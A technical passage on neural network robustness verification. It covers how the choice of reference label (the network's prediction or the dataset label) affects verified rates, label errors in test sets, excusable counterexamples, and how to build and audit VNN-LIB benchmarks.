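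The evaluation used the first 100 images of the test set and kept, for each network, only those it classified correctly. This left 1,154 of the 1,200 pairs of network and image across twelve networks. The 46 excluded pairs are spread unevenly. For the network nn, whose accuracy on the full test set is 75.7%, timeouts or memory errors left the search incomplete for 4.938% of the images, which is consistent with 4 out of 81. For relu_4_1024, whose accuracy is 94.1%, the figure is 19.355%, which is consistent with 18 out of 93. If 81 and 93 are the numbers of images kept, nn accounts for 19 of the excluded pairs, relu_4_1024 for 7, and the other ten networks together for 20.

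Robust accuracy in Bosman and colleagues' results is therefore the conditional verified rate, calculated on a different set of images for each network. Even if the network nn had a rate of 100% at some radius, its verified accuracy on the 100 test images would be only 81%. The ranking of networks also depends on the radius. On the training images, the network net has a higher rate than relu_4_1024 at ε = 0.012 (100% against 93%) but a lower rate at ε = 0.04 (49% against 66%). Bosman and colleagues use this to argue for comparing whole distributions of critical ε. Multiplying the share of images still verified at a given radius in such a distribution by the network's clean accuracy on the same images gives verified accuracy at that radius, so the distribution and clean accuracy should be reported together.

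The excluded images also affect the study's main statistical finding. Bosman and colleagues found that the critical ε values of 11 of the 12 networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed. With dataset labels, a misclassified image has no positive radius within which the network is always right, so its critical ε is naturally set to zero. Zero has no logarithm, so even one such image strictly rules out a log-normal distribution.

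One could still fit the curve to the positive values and test it against all 100 images. The study used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which multiplies the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions by the square root of the sample size. If nn has 19 zeros, the gap at zero is already 0.19, and multiplying by 10 gives 1.9. This is well above the usual 5% threshold of about 1.36, so the test would reject the log-normal distribution whatever the other 81 values were. For relu_4_1024, 7 zeros would give 0.7, which is not enough to reject it.

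Zeros appeared later in the study, when the search did not prove any radius above zero for some correctly classified images in six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Bosman and colleagues marked the log-normal test as invalid for these networks. Including misclassified images would cause the same problem for every network that makes a mistake.

With dataset labels, a better description of all the images would have two parts, the share of errors at zero and a log-normal curve for the rest. With prediction labels, the errors would have positive radii. The test would remain valid, but the errors' radii would be mostly small and would increase the share of low values in the distribution, so a log-normal curve may or may not still fit. The finding is best understood as applying to correctly classified images.

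### Random seeds and an unstated rule for errors

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, asked how much retraining the same network with a different random seed changes its robustness rate. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten on Mars Frost, a dataset of Mars photographs for detecting surface frost. Training stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST and 84% for Mars Frost. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test inputs, allowing five minutes per query.

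The MNIST networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Their certified robustness at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For Mars Frost, the standard deviation was 4.9 to 6.3 points at five of the six radii and 11.8 points at the largest.

Le and Cao define robustness as stability, but they don't say how they counted misclassified inputs, or which label they wrote into the queries. For MNIST this hardly matters, because a network with 99.4% accuracy should misclassify about one of the 100 inputs at most. For Mars Frost it matters a good deal, since about 16 of the 100 should be wrong if these inputs are typical:

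| Radius | Reported mean | If it is a stability rate, verified accuracy is | If it is verified accuracy, the conditional rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 77.3% | 61% to 77% | 92% |
| 0.0006 | 62.1% | 46% to 62% | 74% |
| 0.0009 | 39.1% | 23% to 39% | 47% |

Results at smaller radii could show whether the reported figures are stability rates or verified accuracy. As ε approaches zero, the stability rate approaches 100%, while verified accuracy approaches clean accuracy, about 84%. A straight line through the means at ε = 0.0003 and 0.0005 reaches 92% at zero, which suggests a stability rate. This is weak evidence, because the decline is gentler at smaller radii and the real curve may level off below 92%.

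The main finding holds either way, at least for MNIST. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for all ten networks, so almost all the variation in verified accuracy must come from the conditional rate. Le and Cao compare this variation with the gains of 2.04 to 9.85 points that 11 papers on certified robustness reported without confidence intervals. Given this variation, A's 7-point lead over B could be due to the random seeds.

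The comparison is probably too harsh on those papers, however. The average MNIST rate fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. On a curve this steep, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift of only about 0.001 in the radius. The networks also had ordinary training, whereas much of the work on certified robustness trains networks to make their robustness easier to prove. Le and Cao did not measure how much the rates of such networks vary. Still, anyone who compares two training methods should train several networks with each.

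### Common sets of images and what they cost

When two networks correctly classify different sets of images, the obvious solution is to compare them only on images that both get right. Bosman and colleagues do this to test whether the same images are fragile for different networks, calculating the rank correlation of the critical ε values for each pair of networks. The average correlation is 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, so a conditional rate depends quite heavily on which images a network is tested on.

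Comparing A and B on a common set of inputs can change which one has the higher rate. Suppose A correctly classifies all 700 inputs that B does, plus 200 others. On the common 700, B's rate is still 80%. A's rate depends on which inputs its 630 proofs cover. If none of them cover the extra 200 inputs, A has proofs for 630 of the common 700, or 90%, which is higher than B's rate. If all of the extra 200 have proofs, A has proofs for only 430 of the common 700, or 61%. Both cases are compatible with the original conditional rates of 70% for A and 80% for B.

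The common set is therefore suitable for comparing the networks' robustness on images both classify correctly, but not for choosing between them, because it leaves out the 200 inputs that A classifies correctly and B does not. It also favours images that are easy to classify, so it may overstate the robustness of both networks.

As with the marabou-cifar10 networks, the common set of images that every network classifies correctly shrinks as more networks are added. The 12 MNIST networks have 46 missing pairs, so their common set contains at least 54 of the first 100 test images, and at most 81 if nn has 19 errors. The ten Mars Frost networks have about 16 errors each, so their common set could contain about 84 images if they all make the same mistakes, or none if the mistakes are spread widely enough. Adding one weak network can also change the rates of all the others, which makes a rate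 on a common set hard to compare with one from a later paper.

Verified accuracy on one fixed random sample avoids these drawbacks. Researchers who also want to compare conditional rates or stability can use prediction labels in the queries and publish the predicted class, dataset label and verifier's result for each image. Readers can then calculate all the rates on the full sample or on any common set.

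## When the dataset label is wrong, ambiguous or changes under perturbation

The rates in the previous section rely on the assumption that the dataset label is correct for the centre input and throughout the perturbation ball. This can fail because annotators sometimes pick the wrong class, some images fit several classes, and a large enough perturbation can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

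### Three classes to compare an output with

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) group definitions of an adversarial example by the class they compare with the network's output on the perturbed input x′. Here p(x) is the predicted class of x, as before, and t(x) is its true class.

| Definition | x′ is adversarial if | What holds if the ball contains no such x′ |
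|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | p(x′) ≠ p(x) | Stability |
| Corrupted instance | p(x′) ≠ t(x) | Robust correctness, provided the dataset label is t(x) |
| Error region | p(x′) ≠ t(x′) | The network is right at every input in the ball |

The three definitions agree under two assumptions. Initial correctness means that the network classifies the centre correctly, p(x) = t(x). Truth proximity means that the true class is the same throughout the ball, t(x′) = t(x) for every x′ in it. Robust correctness guarantees correct predictions throughout the ball if truth proximity holds, but stability guarantees them only if both assumptions hold.

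Without truth proximity, a network can be verified on a ball and still misclassify inputs in it, as the example network shows. It classifies u = (0.9, 0.3) as "give way", which is also the dataset label, and a verifier can prove that this classification holds throughout the ball with ε = 0.1. Suppose that people read signs near u as "give way" only if a is at least 0.85, and as "stop" otherwise. The ball contains (0.82, 0.3), which people would read as "stop", but the logits there are 1.64, 0.6 and 1.0, so the network classifies it as "give way". The proof is valid whether the reference is the prediction or the dataset label, so neither choice reveals this error.

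Diochnos and colleagues measured how much the definitions can differ on a problem simple enough for exact calculation. An input is a string of 100 random bits, and its true class is 1 if every bit in a certain subset is 1. The learning algorithm, FIND-S, starts from the rule that all 100 bits must be 1, and drops a bit from the rule whenever that bit is 0 in a training example of class 1. If the subset has 20 bits, only about one random input in a million has class 1, so a training set of 7,232 examples almost never includes one and the rule keeps all 100 bits. The rule then outputs 0 for practically every input, and its error rate is about one in a million.

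An adversary can change this rule's answer only by turning every 0 in the input into a 1, which takes about 50 flips on average. Making the answer wrong takes only about 10 flips, one for each 0 among the 20 relevant bits. The true class is then 1, but the rule still answers 0 because zeros remain elsewhere. Comparing the output with the true class of the original input also gives a distance of about 50 flips. Using either the prediction or the original label as the reference therefore overstates the distance to the nearest mistake by a factor of five.

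A verifier can also report errors that do not exist. When the subset had at most eight bits, FIND-S learned the true rule exactly, so no perturbation could make it err. Flipping about four bits, on average, still changes the answer of an eight-bit rule, and a verifier using either label would report these correct changes as counterexamples.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason. They can calculate robustness under this definition because a formula gives the true class in their problem. For photographs, this robustness typically can't be measured because perturbed inputs have no labels, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) note in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. A person can label one counterexample, but a proof would need the true class of every input in the ball, and a formula that gave those classes could replace the network.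 Wang and colleagues therefore compare outputs with the label of the original input, as most work on robust accuracy does.

The formula for robust accuracy in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) compares each output with the true class of the centre, so it measures robust correctness in the sense used so far. The paper describes robust accuracy as measuring "stability rather than correctness" because matching the centre's true class doesn't guarantee a right answer at x′.

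### Wrong labels in test sets

An image's dataset label can be wrong even before the image is perturbed. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged images for which a trained model strongly preferred another class. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged image and chose the given label, the algorithm's suggestion, both, or neither. An image counted as mislabelled if fewer than three workers chose the given label alone.

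| Test set | Images | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Share of the set | Errors with an agreed replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |

These shares are lower bounds, because nobody checked the images that the algorithm didn't flag. The last column matters for verification because a query needs a class to replace the wrong one. For CIFAR-10, a majority of workers agreed on a replacement for only a third of the errors. In 597 of the ImageNet cases, the majority saw both classes in the picture.

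Later work on ImageNet found about twice as many errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel the whole validation set with the help of model suggestions. They estimated that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They also found that 33.3% of the images show objects from several ImageNet classes and 3.8% show no object from any ImageNet class.

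Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, had several models vote on which labels were acceptable for the first 100 images of six test sets, then checked the results by hand. Against these sets of labels, the original labels scored 0.991 for MNIST, 0.975 for CIFAR-10 and 0.569 for ImageNet. An image also lowers the score if its single label leaves out other objects in the picture, so the ImageNet score doesn't mean that 43% of the labels are wrong. All these scores are rough. The printed formula would limit a single label out of ten classes to 0.9, so Pang and colleagues must have calculated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 scores in some other way.

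Label errors have little effect on the overall rates for the datasets most used in verification. Correcting the labels of k images can change verified accuracy by at most k divided by the number of images. The known errors could change it by at most 0.15 percentage points on MNIST and 0.54 on CIFAR-10, far less than the 7.1-point gap between GloRo and BCP. On ImageNet the limit is about 12 points, though the real effect is probably much smaller. With the new labels, and with any valid label counted as correct, the ordinary accuracy of supervised models rose by at most 1.2%.

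Wrong labels matter more in studies of misclassified images. The convolutional MNIST network with 98.62% accuracy gets 138 test images wrong, and annotators may have mislabeled up to 15 of these, or 11%. For a network with 99.4% accuracy, up to 15 of the 60 misclassified images, or 25%, could be mislabeled.

### A mislabelled image that the network gets right

One of the errors that Northcutt and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 is a picture of a frog with the label "cat". What happens to it depends on the reference label and on what the network predicts:

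| Treatment | The network predicts "frog" | The network predicts "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset label, misclassified images discarded | The image drops out of the benchmark | The image stays, and a proof shows that a wrong answer persists |
| Dataset label, misclassified images counted as failures | A right answer counts as a failure | A proof that a wrong answer persists raises verified accuracy |
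| Prediction label | The image stays, and a proof shows that a right answer persists | The image stays, and a proof shows that a wrong answer persists |

The usual filter therefore removes mislabelled images that the network classifies correctly and keeps those on which the network repeats the annotator's mistake. Stronger networks may repeat more of these mistakes. Among ImageNet images with a wrong label and an agreed replacement, Northcutt and colleagues found that the models with the highest accuracy on the original labels had the lowest accuracy on the corrected ones.

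Using the network's prediction as the reference label keeps the frog image in the benchmark, but doesn't by itself correct the rates. The image still counts as a failure in verified accuracy as long as its dataset label is "cat". Once someone corrects that label, the verifier's existing result for "frog" can be used.

Network A from the previous section classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and 630 of those have proofs. Another 20 proofs are among its 100 errors. If five of the errors turn out to be label errors on which the network was right, and three of these five have proofs, clean accuracy rises from 90% to 90.5% and verified accuracy from 63% to 63.3%. The conditional verified rate falls from 70% to 69.9%, and the verified stability rate stays at 65%. If the original queries used dataset labels, the researcher would have to run the verifier again on the five images, because its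 earlier counterexamples were the unperturbed images themselves.

### Queries that accept several labels

Some images have no single right label, so correcting the label doesn't help. Volkov and colleagues describe an ImageNet picture labeled "computer mouse" that also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. Some handwritten digits could be either a 4 or a 9. If a query uses only one reference label, any switch from it to another acceptable label counts as a counterexample.

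Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, replace the single label with a set of labels, E(x). Their property requires p(x′) to be in E(x) for every x′ in the ball, including x itself. A counterexample is therefore an input at which some class outside the set scores at least as high as every class in it:

there is an x′ in B(x, ε) and a class i outside E(x) with f_i(x′) ≥ f_j(x′) for every j in E(x)

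For the example network and the set {1, 2}, the last assertion of the VNN-LIB file becomes

```
(assert (and (<= Y[1] Y[0])
             (<= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

With more classes outside the set, the file needs one such "and" for each of them, joined by "or". The misclassified input w = (0.2, 0.52) had a counterexample under either single label, because the network switches between "speed limit" and "stop" near it. Under the set {1, 2}, robustness can be proved, since the logit of "give way" never exceeds 0.6 in the ball and that of "stop" is always 1. But a driver needs to know which of the two signs it is, so the set has to reflect what the picture could reasonably show, not merely which classes the network confuses.

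Afzal and colleagues compare their property with *affinity robustness*, which Leino and Fredrikson proposed earlier. In affinity robustness, an expert supplies several sets of related classes. For some number k, the k highest-scoring classes must stay the same throughout the ball and all belong to one of the expert's sets. Neither property implies the other. For example, if the set is {1, 7} and the two leading classes change from 1 and 7 to 7 and 3, the top answer is still acceptable, but affinity robustness fails for every k.

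### Recounting the false positives

Afzal and colleagues set out to measure how many counterexamples to ordinary stability are *false positives*, meaning that an expert would accept the network's prediction at x′. This is the error-region comparison with a set of true classes. Since experts can't look at thousands of images, they used other networks instead, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label counted as acceptable if at least three of the nine or four of the 13 networks predicted it, about 30% in each case. If no label had that much support, they lowered the threshold one vote at a time, and if it reached a single vote, they used the most confident prediction.

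They ran α,β-CROWN on six networks from VNN-COMP, using 1,000 random images from each dataset. The ensemble then judged every counterexample:

| Network | ε | False positives | All counterexamples | False-positive rate | Proved | Timed out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 256×2 | 0.03 | 48 | 695 | 6.9% | 294 | 4 | 993 |
| MNIST 256×2 | 0.05 | 49 | 881 | 5.6% | 96 | 16 | 993 |
| MNIST 256×4 | 0.03 | 30 | 340 | 8.8% | 518 | 68 | 926 |
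| MNIST 256×4 | 0.05 | 33 | 584 | 5.7% | 160 | 182 | 926 |
| MNIST 256×6 | 0.03 | 16 | 313 | 5.1% | 402 | 125 | 840 |
| MNIST 256×6 | 0.05 | 14 | 507 | 2.8% | 102 | 231 | 840 |
| CIFAR-10 base | 0.03 | 12 | 615 | 2.0% | 14 | 38 | 667 |
| CIFAR-10 deep | 0.03 | 18 | 691 | 2.6% | 10 | 36 | 737 |
| CIFAR-10 wide | 0.03 | 45 | 925 | 4.9% | 13 | 62 | 1,000 |

The paper reports false-positive rates of 6.9% for the MNIST benchmarks and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these figures match only the first row for each dataset. Pooling all the rows gives 5.7% for MNIST (190 of 3,320 counterexamples) and 3.4% for CIFAR-10 (75 of 2,231), a much smaller gap. The wide CIFAR-10 network's rate, 4.9%, also lies between the deepest MNIST network's rates at the two radii, 5.1% and 2.8%. This weakens the paper's suggestion that MNIST has more false positives because its digits more often resemble one another.

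Afzal and colleagues don't explain why the totals fall short of 1,000 for most networks. Filtering out misclassified images would produce the same total at both radii, as in the MNIST rows. But the total for the wide CIFAR-10 network is the full 1,000, and such a small network is very unlikely to classify 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images correctly.

If the paper kept its misclassified images, they could have raised its false-positive rate. The paper defines robustness by the network's own prediction, so if the network misclassifies an image like w but classifies a nearby point correctly, that point is a counterexample with an acceptable label. The ensemble would count it as a false positive even though the image is unambiguous.

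### How well an ensemble replaces a person

A weakness of this method is that the ensemble may share the tested network's mistakes. All the classifiers come from the repository of the verifier ERAN, and most were trained for robustness (six of the nine for MNIST and nine of the 13 for CIFAR-10). If three MNIST networks classify a distorted 1 as a 3, then 3 becomes an acceptable answer.

Networks with l-infinity robust training seem to ignore much the same image changes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) alters images so that their representation in a chosen layer of a network changes strongly while the response of an output unit stays the same. When other networks with l-infinity robust training classified images made this way for one such network, their accuracy stayed at its ceiling or increased across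 the layer depths tested.

Afzal and colleagues checked the ensemble's classifications by eye for the first row of each dataset. For MNIST, 13 of the 48 counterexamples that the ensemble classified as excusable were genuine errors, and 44 of the 647 that it classified as genuine were excusable. The corrected number of false positives is therefore 48 − 13 + 44 = 79 out of 695, or 11.4%. The paper reports 12.86%, which is inconsistent with its true-positive figure of 88.63%, because the two add up to more than 100%. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 12 − 4 + 27 = 35 out of 615, or 5.7%.

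The 13 wrongly excused errors give the objection some support, since they make up more than a quarter of the counterexamples the ensemble excused. But the ensemble more often made the opposite mistake of treating excusable counterexamples as genuine errors. It excused only 35 of the 79 excusable counterexamples for MNIST and 8 of the 35 for CIFAR-10. Its classification matched the manual one in 91.8% of the MNIST cases and 95.0% of the CIFAR-10 cases. This is little better than calling every counterexample genuine, which would have matched in 88.6% and 94.3%.

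More varied judges would share fewer errors, but they may also be worse at the task. The four vision-language models that Pang and colleagues tested scored between 0.58 and 0.82 on MNIST, against 0.991 for the original labels. Human annotators make mistakes too. In a case study that Volkov and colleagues cite, trained annotators re-examined difficult ImageNet images on which GPT-4o disagreed with them, and accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time.

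The last experiment included the ensemble's labels for the unperturbed image in the query itself. For the smallest MNIST network at ε = 0.03, manually checked false positives fell from 79 to 22, or 3.2% of the counterexamples. However, the number of counterexamples fell only from 695 to 682, and the number of proofs rose only from 294 to 307. For most images with an excusable counterexample, the verifier evidently found another that was not excusable. At ε = 0.05, the number of proofs for the same network rose by seven.

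Afzal and colleagues conclude that the usual property is too conservative and can keep a verifier from declaring a trustworthy network trustworthy. The 13 extra proofs are 1.3% of the images, so this seems rare, at least for this network. Label sets improved the quality of the counterexamples much more than they increased the number of proofs, which helps developers who want to look at real failures. The totals for the other two MNIST networks differ between the two experiments, again without explanation, so their proof counts aren't directly comparable.

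The paper leaves proved cases out of its manual analysis, so nobody checked the new proofs by eye. Shared errors would do the most damage here, because a label wrongly included in the set E(x) weakens the guarantee without showing up in the result, while a wrongly excused counterexample can at least be inspected.

### Proofs that hold while the true class changes

A verifier can also prove that the network's prediction stays constant when it should change. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) study perturbed inputs whose true class has changed but whose prediction hasn't, which they call *invariance-based adversarial examples*. Verification can't detect them with either the original prediction or the dataset label as the reference, because the output at x′ matches both.

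One of their examples shows how this can happen on MNIST. Suppose a classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. With ε = 0.4, a black pixel can rise to at most 0.4 and a white one can fall to at most 0.6, so neither crosses the threshold. The black-and-white image is therefore the same throughout the ball, and the classifier's prediction cannot change, even when the perturbation draws a new digit in grey that a person can see.

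Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on a network with a verified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at ε = 0.4. They took a test digit, searched for the closest training image of a different class after small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it as far as the ε-ball allowed. They also edited 50 digits by hand under the same limit. Forty people labelled the results, and an attempt counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

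The automated method succeeded for 21 of 100 digits at ε = 0.3 and for 37 at ε = 0.4. Editing by hand succeeded for 88% of the digits at ε = 0.4. On all 100 automated examples at ε = 0.4, successful or not, the certified network agreed with the original test label 96% of the time and with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues stress that the certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps predicting the original label, which is no longer right for many of these images.

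The excusable counterexamples and the misleading proofs both arise when the true class changes inside the ball. A network that classifies every input in the ball correctly must then change its output, so it fails the query, and any network that passes must misclassify some of those inputs. Changing the training method or the verifier cannot avoid this, so the set of allowed inputs has to change.

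The natural limit for the radius is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different true class, which Tramèr and colleagues write as ε*(x). Truth proximity holds below this distance. They also prove that constructing a distance measure that always places inputs of the same class closer than those of other classes is at least as hard as solving the classification problem. So nobody can calculate ε*(x) for photographs in general, but a dataset gives a partial check on the radius. If two images with different, correct labels lie within 2ε of each other, the point halfway between them belongs to both balls, so no network can have robust correctness at both images.

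Passing this check doesn't show that a radius is safe. MNIST images are centred and nearly black and white, so the dataset contains few of the odd grey digits that Tramèr and colleagues made. A network can therefore be too insensitive and still have excellent test accuracy.

A radius of 0.4 is also much larger than is typical. The contests' queries on fully connected MNIST networks use radii of 0.03 and 0.05, at which a perturbation can hardly turn one digit into another. The false positives at these radii more likely come from digits that were already ambiguous, such as the 0 that looked like a 6 in Afzal and colleagues' example.

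For CIFAR-10, the usual radii are closer to the size at which a perturbation can change the correct label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. If so, up to 10 of the network's 26 percentage points of error may come from such images. Extrapolating from many training runs, they also predict that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, however large the network and its training set.

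Afzal and colleagues used almost the same radius for CIFAR-10, 0.03 (about 7.7/255), and manually excused 35 counterexamples among 667 images, or 5%. The two figures are of the same order of magnitude, although the networks and the ways of finding counterexamples differ. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on robustly trained networks produce images that fool people more easily, so the problem should grow as networks improve. The problem is probably much smaller at 2/255, the other common radius for CIFAR-10, but neither study measured it there.

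Muthukumar and colleagues propose changing the shape of the set instead of its size. Their measure, *projected displacement*, treats the directions from x towards training images of other classes as unsafe. For each unsafe direction, it divides how far a perturbation moves the image in that direction by how far the image would have to move for its class to change. The perturbation's threat is the largest of these ratios. A weak change towards another class can therefore have a higher threat than blur or noise that strongly alters every pixel.

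If there are finitely many unsafe directions, a limit on this threat is a list of linear inequalities, which a verifier could in principle use in place of the ball. Muthukumar and colleagues tested the threat only with attacks. Wrong labels are a problem for this method too. If a training image of the same class as x is mislabelled, a harmless direction would count as unsafe, and a proof would leave out perturbations that it ought to cover.

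## Building a benchmark and checking which label it used

A benchmark's builder can prevent most doubts about labels by recording the network's prediction for each image next to the dataset label. Without this record, a reader can often work out from the query files which label the benchmark used, but only if it contains images that the network misclassifies.

### Building the benchmark

The order of the steps matters, because each one limits what the builder can adjust later.

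1. Write down the claim that the results should support.
2. Choose the reference label that fits the claim.
3. Draw the sample, with a fixed random seed or by taking the first images of the test set, before running the network on any of them.
4. Run the exported network, which is the file that the verifiers will receive, with the same preprocessing that the queries will use.
5. For every image, record the predicted class, the dataset label and the lead of the highest logit over the second highest.
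6. Remove images only under written rules, and log which rule removed which image.
7. Write the queries.
8. Publish the number of images left after each step, along with the verifier's results.

Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues verified part of a satellite fault detector in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025). The detector sorts faults in the reaction wheels into four types with three urgency levels each. When a wheel has a type D fault of the second level, the detector reports the right level in 79.7% of cases and the third level in 19.2%. The paper defines robustness by the classifier's own output, so a proof for one of the cases in that 19.2% would mean that noise cannot stop the detector from overstating the urgency. Such a proof supports a claim that noise doesn't change the alarm, but not that the alarm is right. The paper notes that ED-324/ARP6983,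 a forthcoming standard for machine learning, calls this form of robustness stability.

Here is a record for four road signs and the example network with logits 2a, 2b and 1. The sign r = (0.3, 0.2) is new, and the builder chose to remove misclassified images.

| Image | Dataset label | Prediction | Lead | Decision | Reference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = (0.9, 0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | Kept | 0 |
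| v = (0.2, 0.8) | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | Removed, misclassified | None |
| w = (0.2, 0.52) | 2 | 1 | 0.04 | Removed, misclassified | None |
| r = (0.3, 0.2) | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | Kept | 2 |

The removed images stay in the record so that anyone who later corrects a dataset label or wants a stability rate can write the missing queries without drawing a new sample. For network A, used earlier to compare rates, the published counts would be 1,000 images drawn, 100 removed as misclassified, 900 queries, 630 proofs, and 270 queries with a counterexample or no answer.

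### Preprocessing

Most networks take scaled inputs, so the builder has to decide whether to do the scaling inside the network file or in the script that writes the queries. If the script subtracts a mean μ from each pixel and divides by σ, it must also divide the radius by σ. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 2/255 becomes about 0.031. If the script instead applies 2/255 to the scaled pixels, it tests a ball a quarter as wide as intended.

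Putting the scaling inside the network avoids this mistake. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues verified a controller whose inputs include an angle between −0.93 and −0.07 and a position between 0.48 and 41.7. They wanted to train it on inputs scaled to the same range, but the verifier CORA, unlike Vehicle, does not support input normalisation, so they trained on scaled data and then added normalisation layers to the start and end of the network. The same solution works for classifiers and lets the builder, the verifier and a later auditor all use unscaled inputs. The radius still needs care, because an ε of 0.1 in the original units is about 12% of the angle's range but only 0.2% of the position's.

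Some preprocessing is too complicated to put into the network. The satellite detector splits a series of measurements wherever the friction changes, estimates the friction in each interval and summarises the changes in histograms. Two small networks then classify the histograms. Longuet and colleagues verified only these networks, using the verifier Marabou, because verifying the whole algorithm was not feasible. Each query is therefore centred on a histogram. A proof covers a noisy signal only if the preprocessing turns that signal into a histogram inside the verified box.

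### Faults that look like misclassification

Suppose a script passes brightness values from 0 to 255 to the example network, which expects values from 0 to 1. The stop sign r becomes (76.5, 51), with logits 153, 102 and 1, so the network classifies it as "give way". The network can output "stop" only if both inputs are below 0.5, which is almost black on this scale, so nearly every stop sign would give a misclassified centre input.

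Dataset labels make the fault obvious, because the verifier reports the centre input as a counterexample for one stop sign after another. In the ball of radius 0.1 around (76.5, 51), the logit of "give way" stays above 152 and the others stay below 103, so with prediction labels the verifier proves the prediction stable and nothing looks wrong. The fault even raises the stability rate, because a radius of 0.1 is tiny on a scale of 0 to 255.

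If the class order is wrong, for example because the network's output 0 means "stop" but the dataset uses 0 for "give way", queries with dataset labels fail at the centre. Queries with predictions are still valid stability queries, so the fault appears only when someone compares the predictions with the dataset labels to calculate verified accuracy. The risk is greatest when a benchmark combines datasets. The builders of the contest's traffic-sign benchmark also tested their networks on Belgian and Chinese signs. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the builders had to renumber the classes to match the German dataset, which shares 23 of the 62 Belgian classes and 15 of the 58 Chinese ones.

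The fourth and fifth steps of the procedure catch both faults, whichever label the queries use, because the builder can compare the network's accuracy on the sample with its published accuracy. A network with 96.45% accuracy should misclassify three or four of 100 random images, and ten or more errors would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 such samples. A very small sample is no use for this check, since the same network has about a 10% chance of misclassifying at least one of three images. Running the network on the whole test set takes little time and gives a much clearer answer.

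### Auditing an existing benchmark

An audit compares three classes for each query: the reference label in the file, the network's prediction at the centre input and the dataset label. Suppose that the builder of the road-sign benchmark had kept v, and that its file contains these assertions:

```
(assert (>= X[0] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.3))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.7))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.9))

(assert (or (<= Y[1] Y[0])
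            (<= Y[1] Y[2])))
```

Under the VNN-COMP convention, the reference label is the class on the smaller side of every inequality in the last assertion, here class 1. This rule applies when the network predicts the class with the highest output. In the ACAS Xu benchmark for collision avoidance, the lowest output determines the advice, so the inequalities are reversed. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 contest comes in both versions of VNN-LIB, so an auditor can check that both files for a query have the same label.

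**Recovering the centre input.** A VNN-LIB file contains the bounds of the input set but not its centre. The centre is the midpoint of the bounds, here (0.2, 0.8), unless the builder clipped the bounds to the valid pixel range. With clipping and ε = 0.03, a black MNIST pixel has bounds of 0 and 0.03, so the midpoint is 0.015 although the pixel's true value is 0. For such a pixel, the auditor can recover the centre by subtracting ε from the upper bound. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black, so using midpoints would lighten most of the image.

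**Run the network.** At (0.2, 0.8), the logits are 0.4, 1.6 and 1.0, so the prediction is class 1.

If the benchmark doesn't list image numbers, the auditor can find the dataset label by searching the test set for the image that matches the recovered centre. For v, the dataset label is class 2.

The reference label equals the prediction and differs from the dataset label, so the builder used the network's prediction. The possible results are:

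| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three classes agree | Either convention |
| The reference label equals only the prediction | Prediction label |
| The reference label equals only the dataset label | Dataset label, with misclassified images kept |
| The reference label equals neither | A fault in preprocessing or class order, a different network or a targeted query |

The second and third explanations can be wrong. The builder may have corrected errors in the dataset and used a label that differs from the public one, or the file may contain the prediction of a different network from the one the auditor runs.

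An auditor should read the script that generated the files to see whether the class number comes from the dataset or from the network's highest output, which network the builder ran, and whether a filter removed images. The builder may have changed the script after generating the files, so the auditor should also run it with its original seed and compare the output with the published files.

### Why correctly classified images cannot settle the question

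For a correctly classified image, the script writes the same number into the query file whether it uses the network's prediction or the dataset label. The two labels differ only for misclassified images, which the usual filter removes, so the query files of a filtered benchmark cannot show which label the script used, however many there are.

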